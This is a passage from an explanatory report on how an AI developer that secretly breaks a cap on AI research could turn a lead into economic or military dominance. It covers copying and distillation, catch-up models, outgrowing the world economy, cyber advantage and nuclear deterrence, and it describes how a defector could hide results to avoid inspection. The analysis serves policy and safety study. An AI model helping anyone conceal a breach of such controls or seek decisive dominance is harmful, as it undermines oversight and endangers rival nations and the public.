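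### Whether AI progress already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

(returns to research) × (increase in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

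where the changes are logarithmic. They took the first term as 1 and the third as 6.5. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure is based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain.

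Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply a benefit of only 2 to 4 percent per point. But the threshold is uncertain too. If the returns to research were 1.9, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and the 9 percent figure would slightly exceed it. The benefit per point has also been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models contribute.

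Feedback through the wider economy could help sustain acceleration if feedback within research is too weak to do so alone. A company with better AI earns more, buys more chips and collects more data, and can then build still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two loops using a result from *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). With illustrative strengths of 0.6 for the research loop and 0.5 for the economic loop, neither would sustain acceleration alone, but together they would. The economic loop is slower because it depends on building chips and data centres, and a secret defector could not easily sell its AI to pay for more of them.

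The most striking recent sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. AI-assisted research could have caused this change, but so could other things. A commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then used two years of accumulated human research at once. In that case, the rapid improvement should end once that research has been used up.

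Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new training method could produce such a jump even if r were below 1.

The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the two leading companies each roughly doubled their rate of improvement on the Epoch index, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. OpenAI dominated the index while only it had the faster rate, and lost that lead after Anthropic sped up too.

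## How quickly rivals can copy a leader's advances

The leads calculated so far are based on the assumption that each side finds every improvement itself. In practice, AI companies learn a great deal from one another. If a compliant rival can copy the defector's discoveries, it progresses faster than it would through its own research alone, and the defector's lead may stop growing.

### How advances spread

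Advances spread most easily through publication. Companies release papers, and some also release their models' weights for anyone to run and study. Researchers also talk to friends at other companies and take what they know with them when they change jobs. Thieves can steal code or weights. Stolen weights are especially useful because the thief can run the leader's model at once, although the thief can't learn from the weights alone how to build the next one.

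Rivals can sometimes copy an advance knowing little more than that it works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because one company's breakthrough shows the others where to put their effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies released their own within months, some using several times less computing power for training.

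Competitors can also learn from a product through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they can also distill a rival's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy.

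Counts of accounts and exchanges don't show how much distillation improved the resulting models. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert credits Moonshot's Kimi K3, a strong model from July 2026, mainly to good work on data, algorithms and training, and thinks distillation played a relatively small part at most. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Small models also retain less of what they copy. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

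A leader can make distillation harder. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. About 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. A 90 percent cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, which might still be plenty, and a 99 percent cut would have left it with 1 billion.

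A company that knew every detail of the leader's new model would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers by reading their papers and hiring their staff.

### A simple catch-up model

Let G be the defector's lead, measured in years of the rival's own research. If the defector moves s times as fast as its rival, the lead grows by s − 1 years every year. If copying closes a fraction μ of the lead per year, then

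dG/dt = (s − 1) − μG

The lead stops growing when copying removes as much as the defector adds, which happens at

G = (s − 1) / μ

Suppose that copying alone would close half of any gap in six months. Then μ is ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.39 per year. The same-chips defector, which is 1.17 times as fast as its rival under the stricter cap, settles about 1.5 months ahead. The more-chips defector, which is twice as fast, settles about 8.7 months ahead. Each builds half of its final lead in the first six months and three-quarters in the first year.

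| Time for copying to close half of a gap (illustrative) | μ | Final lead of the same-chips defector | Final lead of the more-chips defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.77 | 0.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 6 months | 1.39 | 1.5 months | 8.7 months |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 2.9 months | 17 months |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 5.9 months | 35 months |
| No copying | 0 | grows by 2 months a year | grows by 12 months a year |

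As μ approaches zero, the final lead rises without limit, but the defector also takes longer to reach it. The lead after t years is

G(t) = (s − 1)/μ × (1 − e^(−μt))

When μt is small, this is almost exactly (s − 1) × t, the lead without copying. If copying took five years to close half of a gap, the more-chips defector would be 11.2 months ahead after one year instead of 12. Slow copying therefore does little to reduce the lead of a defector that needs only a year or two.

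The model treats every advance as equally easy to copy and leaves out the minimum delay for a training run. It also measures the lead by how long the rival would need to reach the defector's present level on its own, but copying gets the rival there sooner. Once the more-chips defector's lead has settled at 8.7 months, the rival is also progressing at twice its unaided speed, so it reaches that level in about 4.3 months. In general, an outside observer would see a lag of G/s.

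### How far followers trail today

The best data on copying compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading closed models. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch's test is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

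Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. On December 3 it was still the best open model, but it was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag also depends on the skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a longer lag for hacking and related skills in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose data developers can't see. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public tests. If so, the four-month figure is too short.

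These estimates measure how long ago the leaders had the ability that followers have now. A lead, as defined here, is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the first measure, but that Chinese developers would need roughly 9 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, counting from when Anthropic announced it in April 2026.

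That forecast may have overestimated the delay. In November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Scaling01 rates Fable 5 within a point of Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. If the two indexes rank models similarly, Moonshot took about seven months to match Mythos Preview.

A compliant rival among the leading companies might trail by much less. OpenAI and Anthropic have followed almost the same path on one of the indexes that scaling01 examined.

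### What the public models leave out

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before its announcement. OpenAI also used a stronger model for the Navier–Stokes proof than any its customers could use. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public test results, so it can miss the strongest models inside a company. Raschka notes that companies may have reached their scores earlier in private.

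Followers have unreleased models too, but when a leader delays a release, its own researchers benefit from the model immediately while nobody outside can distil or study it. Public comparisons therefore tend to understate how far ahead the leaders are.

The published lags can still give a rough idea of μ. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If research effort differed tenfold and λ were 0.5, the leader would be about 3.2 times as fast. Setting the observed lag equal to G/s and solving for μ gives

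μ = (s − 1) / (s × lag)

A lag of four months implies that copying halves a gap in about four months, and a lag of ten months implies about ten. The worked example assumes six months, which is within this range. The calculation is crude because the companies differ in much more than computing power and the gap between them may still be changing.

Copying has evidently kept followers close to the leaders without letting them overtake. Epoch AI concludes that copying probably can't fully make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. It also warns that leaders can speed up their research by running more copies of the best models, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

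### What a few months are worth

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete to convert the lag between open and closed models into a difference in ability. Open models trail by about 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

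If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 2^8, or 256. If copying also became ten times as fast, the lag would shrink to about two weeks and the ratio would remain 1.74. The danger from a lead of a few months depends on whether copying speeds up along with research.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write in *AI and International Security* that if AI made research on detecting submarines ten times as fast from 2030, the following decade would bring a century's worth of progress at the old pace. At that speed, an eight-month lead would be worth almost seven years of progress at today's pace. How AI spreads affects how fast a leader's advantage erodes, and Pruet and colleagues count it among the characteristics of AI most likely to affect international security.

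### Why a compute advantage may buy less and less

Better chips and algorithms help both leaders and followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how these improvements let more developers afford any given capability, while those with the largest budgets reach new capabilities first. Researchers at MIT argue that the leaders' advantage should eventually shrink.

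Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose spending on training grows 3.6-fold every year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both start with the same budget. Chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective each year and algorithms 2.8 times as efficient, for both developers. They train on the same kind of data, and their prediction error, or loss, falls with effective computing power C according to

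L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The small exponent makes returns diminish quickly. Each tenfold increase in C removes only about 30 percent of the loss above the floor of 1.7. The leader pulls ahead at first, but it has little left to gain as it nears the floor, and the meek developer approaches the same floor.

With these figures, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. (Murray's article from MIT's business school, *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, gives roughly five years.) After ten years, the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, yet the gap has fallen to 0.09. A fourfold advantage in training compute would matter much less, lowering the loss above the floor by 19 percent, and the gap would keep shrinking as both sides improved.

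The argument has an important weakness when applied to a defector. It assumes that everyone gets the same algorithms at the same time, but the defector's extra copies are supposed to give it better algorithms than everyone else. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their model holds when AIs learn by reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves, because these AIs no longer just imitate a fixed body of human text. Their real-world evidence is mixed. Cheap models have been converging with the best ones on a knowledge test, but models of a fixed size may not be converging.

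*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability. The gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, but it persists or grows on many measures without one.

Suppose that one model makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps and another on 0.1 percent. On a ten-step task, they succeed about 90 and 99 percent of the time, so they look similar. But the first can finish tasks of only up to about 69 steps at least half the time, while the second can manage about 693. A rival that needs AI for short, routine work would soon do nearly as well as the defector, but one that needs it for very long projects might stay far behind.

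Contests are different because being slightly better can be enough to win. A chess program on a cheap smartphone can beat any human champion, but it may still lose to a stronger program. Fogelson and colleagues add that even where the gap eventually closes, it usually widens first, which can leave the leader ahead for a long time. If the leader keeps its algorithms secret, followers take longer to catch up, but they still catch up on measures with an upper limit as long as some shared progress continues.

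### Fewer people to leak the secrets

Kokotajlo expects copying to become much less effective once AI does most of the research. Human engineers need months to reverse-engineer a new product and build their own version. If the leader's research ran at 100 times today's speed, the product would be obsolete long before they finished.

A critic replied that copying should speed up at least as much as invention, because rivals will have AI too and a copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true of countries with equally good AI. But in a rapid intelligence explosion, a rival six months behind might have AI that was still worse at research than the best humans.

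In the catch-up model, the size of the lead depends heavily on this disagreement. If a leader moves 100 times as fast as its rival and μ stays at 1.39, the lead settles at 99/1.39, or about 71 years of the rival's own research. If μ also rises a hundredfold, the lead settles at about 8.6 months. In the worked example, however, the rival starts with the same AI as the defector and is always at least half as fast. It can use its own 20,000 copies to work on whatever it learns about the defector's methods, so Kokotajlo's point about human speed applies only if the defector first gets far ahead.

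Kokotajlo's argument about secrecy applies more directly. Today, thousands of people at AI companies know something valuable. If AI copies did the research, hardly anyone would need to know the details, a foreign spy could not get a job as one of the researchers, and the company could stop copies from leaking secrets more easily than it can stop people. A leader with better AI would also be harder to hack.

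Leading companies have not reached that point. Anthropic estimates that AI led about a quarter of the company's research and development work in August 2026, so its staff still know a great deal. Automation would also make theft more rewarding, because anyone who stole the weights would get the AI that does the leader's research.

The critic agreed that spying and hacking would become harder, but thought that they account for little of today's copying and that more of it comes from companies selling and publicising what they make, as OpenAI did with o1. A leader could stop selling, but it would give up large revenues. Kokotajlo answers that the leader would sell its second-best models and keep the best for itself. Rivals could then still learn from its products, but only from older ones.

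### A defector with something to hide

A defector that secretly breaks the cap has a further reason to hide its results, since revealing a model far better than what 20,000 copies should have been able to produce would invite an inspection. If it publishes nothing and sells nothing new, rivals can't study its products or even learn that a breakthrough is possible, while it can still read whatever they publish.

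A defector that works in secret can't sell its best models to pay for chips, recruit openly, or learn from millions of users what its models get wrong. It must also limit what its own staff and suppliers know, which slows down ordinary work.

Whether secrecy is worth the lost research effort depends on the size of the defector's initial advantage. Suppose secrecy doubles the time a rival needs to close half of a gap by copying, from six months to a year, but reduces the defector's research effort by a quarter. The more-chips defector would then be 1.73 times as fast as its rival instead of twice as fast, and its final lead would grow from 8.7 months to nearly 13. The same-chips defector would be only about 1 percent faster than its rival, and its final lead would shrink from 1.5 months to about a week.

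## When a lead becomes dominance

In the worked example, the more-chips defector ends up 8.7 months ahead of its rival and the same-chips defector about 1.5 months ahead. Neither lead is dominance in itself. To become dominant, a defector would have to use those months to build either an economy larger than everyone else's combined or weapons that nobody could resist, before its rivals stopped it.

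### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. National economies have recently grown exponentially, doubling roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays fixed, so one that starts eight times as large as the other is still eight times as large a century later.

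Davidson argues that this would change once AI and robots could do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, which would produce more output and pay for still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much, as Davidson acknowledges. The article illustrates the idea with hyperbolic growth:

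Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. An economy on this path grows at a rate of kY, so a larger one grows faster. In the next table, which uses illustrative values, two economies start at 60 and 40 units and k is 0.0005, so they initially grow by 3 and 2 percent a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share of the total |
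|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy follows the same curve with a constant delay of 16.7 years. This delay makes the larger economy 1.5 times the size of the smaller one at first, and 51 times its size by year 33. Most of the divergence comes at the end, when growth is extremely fast. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years before one country could leave the rest far behind.

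### Trade, copying and precedent

The table treats each country as self-contained, but countries that trade with one another grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to outgrow everyone else, the other countries could form a bloc with three times its output and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies.

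The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half on its own. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. That figure makes sense only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times a 25 percent share would be 200 percent.

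Even a country with more than half of world output can't make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could make more chips on its own. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the total. If its economy doubled every year, it would regain its earlier output in 19 months, and if it doubled every month, in seven weeks. The leader might also avoid the loss, because a credible threat to stop trading could win it better terms. But Davidson's supposition has every country losing the same proportion of its output, and a leader that relied unusually heavily on foreign machines could lose its majority.

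Davidson finds the third objection, diffusion, the most convincing. Copying helped Japan and later China to grow faster than the United States. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling many products abroad, lowering national income to raise the country's share of world income.

Companies would have strong reasons to resist attempts to block diffusion. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to tell German manufacturers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany, and the German government could tax the output. Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. A group that had seized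 power in a coup might make that effort, as might a US-led alliance that extended today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. If 100 people each control an equal share of output, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that the members might accept the risk, be held together by a shared ideology, or use AI to make promises they can't break. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

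### Simulating a runaway lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models a similar contest between two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In the model, better AI spreads more widely, developers learn from wider use how to improve it, and the extra income pays for hardware. Copying and other forces narrow the gap between the economies.

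When hardware is plentiful, the outcome depends on four numbers. Let a be the rate at which a gap in AI quality would grow by itself, and b the same rate for a gap in use. Either is negative if the gap would shrink. Let c be the effect of wider use on quality and d the effect of better quality on use. A lead fades only if

a + b < 0 and a × b > c × d

For example, if a and b are both −0.2, each gap would shrink by itself, but the lead still grows if c and d are both above 0.2. A leader can therefore widen its lead without an intelligence explosion.

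Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations in which the leader started with an advantage lasting between 3 and 24 months. About 21 percent returned towards parity. In about half, the leader had a hundred times its rival's income within 20 years. Longer head starts made gaps this large more common but hardly changed how many simulations returned towards parity.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew values of a evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which built self-reinforcing AI progress into about five simulations in eight. Roughly 78 percent of those reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. The top of the range also assumes that a quarter of the leader's software speedup survives copying, which nobody has measured. In the model, self-reinforcing AI progress is by far the most likely route to a runaway economic lead, but the model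 doesn't estimate how likely such progress is. Even on that route, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear.

### Britain's lead

The Industrial Revolution is the best historical test of whether an economic lead becomes dominance, and Britain's lead did not last. Parliament restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but spies and entrepreneurs still got designs and expertise out of the country. Other countries industrialised, and by the end of the nineteenth century the United States had a larger economy than Britain. Britain acquired a vast empire but never came close to ruling the other great powers.

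Britain also never met Davidson's conditions. Even at its peak, it produced far less than half of world output, and its economy took decades to double. Its history is good evidence that rivals can copy a new technology over several decades despite laws against it, but much weaker evidence about a leader that starts with half of world output and doubles its own output every year.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published by White House economists in January 2026, asks whether AI could repeat the Great Divergence, when industrialising nations began to grow faster than the rest of the world. The paper also serves a political purpose by promoting the Trump administration's policies as the basis for American dominance in AI. But the history it cites is poor support for dominance by one country, because several countries pulled ahead during the Great Divergence and remained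 rivals.

### Factories that build factories

A firm would find it harder than a country to become dominant because it starts with so little of the world's physical capital (machines, factories, buildings and infrastructure). Davidson imagines a company that has gained a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating research first and then buying most of the world's chips. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. Even if the company spent $1 trillion a year, it could not buy enough capital to overtake the rest of the world, so it would have to build capital that reproduced itself.

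Suppose that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

and passes the rest of the world. Reaching $400 trillion takes about 8.6 doublings, so everything depends on how long each one takes.

| Time for capital to double | Time to grow from $1 trillion to $400 trillion |
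|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | 8.6 years |

These figures hold the rest of the world's capital constant. If that capital doubled every five years, a company whose capital doubled every year would need nearly 11 years.

The more-chips defector would have any given level of AI to itself for only about 4.3 months, because its rival speeds up by copying it. Even if the defector began with $1 trillion of robots and factories, they would have to double every 15 days to overtake the rest of the world in that time. The same-chips defector's robots and factories would have to double more often than every five days.

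Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI reached human level, and bet against monthly doubling. According to a later note in the article, the relevant AI is the much more capable kind that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, which makes fast enough doubling more plausible. Kokotajlo is more confident, and thinks a six-month lead in a very rapid explosion might let even a country as small as Israel outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He gives more than a 5 percent chance that superintelligent AIs could design and build something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months.

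More AI copies can improve a factory's design, but existing factories still have to make the equipment for the first new ones, so the company would need help from manufacturers. A supplier without competitors, such as ASML, could demand a large share of the profits or wait for another AI company to catch up.

### Making a temporary lead permanent

An economic lead could fade after growth reached its technological limits, as slower countries caught up. Davidson suggests that a leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had 90 percent of world output when space industry became feasible might take 90 percent of the solar system's resources, and others could not later catch up by copying its technology.

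If countries took resources in proportion to their output, their shares of world output would stay the same. A country with 60 percent could reach 99 percent by claiming resources only if whoever arrived first could keep others out. Davidson leaves open whether they could. Other countries would also have a strong reason to intervene before the leader claimed so much.

### How large a military lead would have to be

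A state might dominate with a much smaller economic lead if its weapons were good enough. In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could probably have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete about ten years later, after iron-hulled steamships appeared. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 10 to 100, a lead of 3 years to about 4 months might have the same effect, and leads of that length are common today.

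Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. Suppose a leader has 30 ideas its rival lacks. The rival needs three years to catch up if it finds 10 ideas a year, but less than four months if AI lets it find 100 a year. Faster progress therefore shortens both the leader's lead in time and the lead it needs to dominate.

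The leader can keep the same lead in time only if it speeds up its own progress too. Kokotajlo compares two companies to cars that enter a ramp three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart if they accelerate equally, but if most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. Published discoveries are like the wind, so a leader that comes up with only a tenth of its new ideas itself has trouble staying years ahead.

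A reader asked whether dominance might depend on how many ideas a leader holds rather than on its lead in time, and Kokotajlo thought it might. If so, faster progress for everyone would give the leader no advantage unless it also hoarded more ideas. In the worked example, the more-chips defector's 8.7-month lead would equal 30 years of progress at today's pace only if progress became about 41 times as fast and copying did not speed up at all. For the same-chips defector's 1.5-month lead to equal the same 30 years, progress would have to become 240 times as fast.

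### Cyber operations

A modest lead could matter most in cyberspace. An attacker that finds an unknown flaw in common software can enter every exposed system that runs it until someone fixes the flaw. Chan and colleagues think a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one in cyberspace. Pruet and colleagues add that new ways of breaking encryption could let a state read its rivals' messages or forge orders.

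Some advantages also appear suddenly. Pruet and colleagues describe military "traps", moves that look attractive unless one plans far enough ahead to see the danger. If seeing it takes ten steps, an AI that plans nine steps ahead walks into the trap and one that plans ten avoids it. One extra step of planning would then decide the outcome, though a further step might add nothing.

These advantages may be brief. A rival can use its own AI to find and fix flaws, disconnect important systems, or restore them from backups. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that American forces use AI to support deception, decentralised command, resilience to cyberattacks and large numbers of weapons. A weaker state could also adopt deception, decentralised command and cyber resilience. A successful cyberattack might cripple an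 economy for weeks, but to dominate a nuclear power the attacker would also have to stop it from retaliating.

### Nuclear deterrence

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any attack for it to retaliate. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Rodriguez in November 2025 that AI's power to give one country total dominance would remain limited as long as its rivals kept a secure second strike.

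In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case that nuclear-armed countries would keep their independence even if a rival outgrew them. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. On this view, even a country that outgrew the rest of the world could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, though the countries it left behind might become poor and unimportant.

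To escape this limit, a leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts that AI could provide either. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Small chances of failure add up quickly. If an attacker must destroy 200 weapons and has a 99 percent chance with each, its chance of destroying them all is

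0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent

At 99.9 percent each, the chance is 82 percent, which still leaves almost one chance in five that a weapon survives. (The figures are illustrative and treat each failure as independent.)

The defender can also respond by keeping its command systems off computer networks, using decoys and choosing some of its movements at random. If missile defences became much better, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. Fearon accepts that an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders would defeat these measures, but thinks nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems.

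AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, from June 2026, takes the opposite view. It agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, because an attacker doesn't know where all the launchers and submarines are and lacks missiles fast and accurate enough to destroy every silo in time. But it argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s.

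Submarines are the most important test. Pruet and colleagues describe efforts to use AI to detect the faint magnetic traces of submarines and combine signals from different sensors. AI might also help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive detectors easier to deploy, although no such breakthrough had been confirmed by February 2026. Even after a breakthrough, the leader would have to build the detectors, deploy them across the oceans and maintain them. That takes much longer than a few months and gives rivals time to adapt their forces. A lead of 8.7 months therefore seems far too short to overcome a large, well-protected nuclear force, though it might threaten a small force kept in a few known places.

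A leader that tried to gain dominance and failed could still cause a disaster. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear-armed states that are less confident they could retaliate to adopt AI in more dangerous ways, which could let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

### How long rivals take to respond

Rivals can limit a lead by responding before it becomes decisive. The table shows the defector's lead when rivals respond effectively, with the response time counted from when the defector's research first speeds up. It uses the catch-up model from the worked example, in which copying alone halves a gap in six months.

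| Time until rivals respond (illustrative) | More-chips defector's lead | Same-chips defector's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 0.4 months |
| 6 months | 4.3 months | 0.7 months |
| 1 year | 6.5 months | 1.1 months |
| 2 years | 8.1 months | 1.4 months |

If a decisive cyber capability required a six-month lead, the more-chips defector would gain that lead after about ten months. Rivals would prevent this by responding sooner, but if they waited longer, they might have their networks disabled. The same-chips defector would never gain a six-month lead, however slowly its rivals responded.

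Governments may struggle to act in time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government in a scenario where human-level AI had been developed. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed that the first country to have such AI would gain a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

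### Dropping the cap or cutting off supplies

The simplest response is for rivals to stop complying with the limit too. A rival of the same-chips defector could then do research just as fast, and copying would close the remaining gap. A single rival of the more-chips defector has too few chips to match it, but four together would have 400,000, as many as the defector. They could match its research if they shared results and divided the work well.

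Rivals could also refuse to sell the defector chips, machines or materials. This wouldn't affect the chips the defector already has, so it works best against one that needs years of growth. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower began to restrict the leader's access to technology and hardware once the leader had five times its income. The table shows how often this prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20 in simulations that would otherwise have reached one.

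| Strength of the restrictions | AI progress feeds on itself | AI progress does not feed on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Strong | 12% | 93% |

When progress fed on itself, starting strong restrictions earlier raised their success rate to about 25 percent, while restricting only the spread of the leader's AI to other markets prevented fewer than 1 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The simulations leave out alliances and military responses, so they understate what a determined group of rivals could do.

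### Threatening force

Pruet and colleagues explain why the temptation to attack depends on how AI improves. If its benefits grow gradually with computing power, a country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a sudden jump could give the leader decisive power, waiting may look worse. In a simplified form, an attack is worthwhile for the rival if

a × q × D > C

where a is the chance that the attack stops the project, q the chance that the defector would otherwise become dominant, D the rival's loss if it did, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. For illustration, suppose that an attack has an even chance of working and costs a tenth as much as being dominated. It is then worthwhile if q is above 20 percent. If attacking would probably start a nuclear war, C may be as large as D, and no value of q justifies it. Sabotage and cyberattacks are more tempting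 because they cost less and victims may not know whom to blame.

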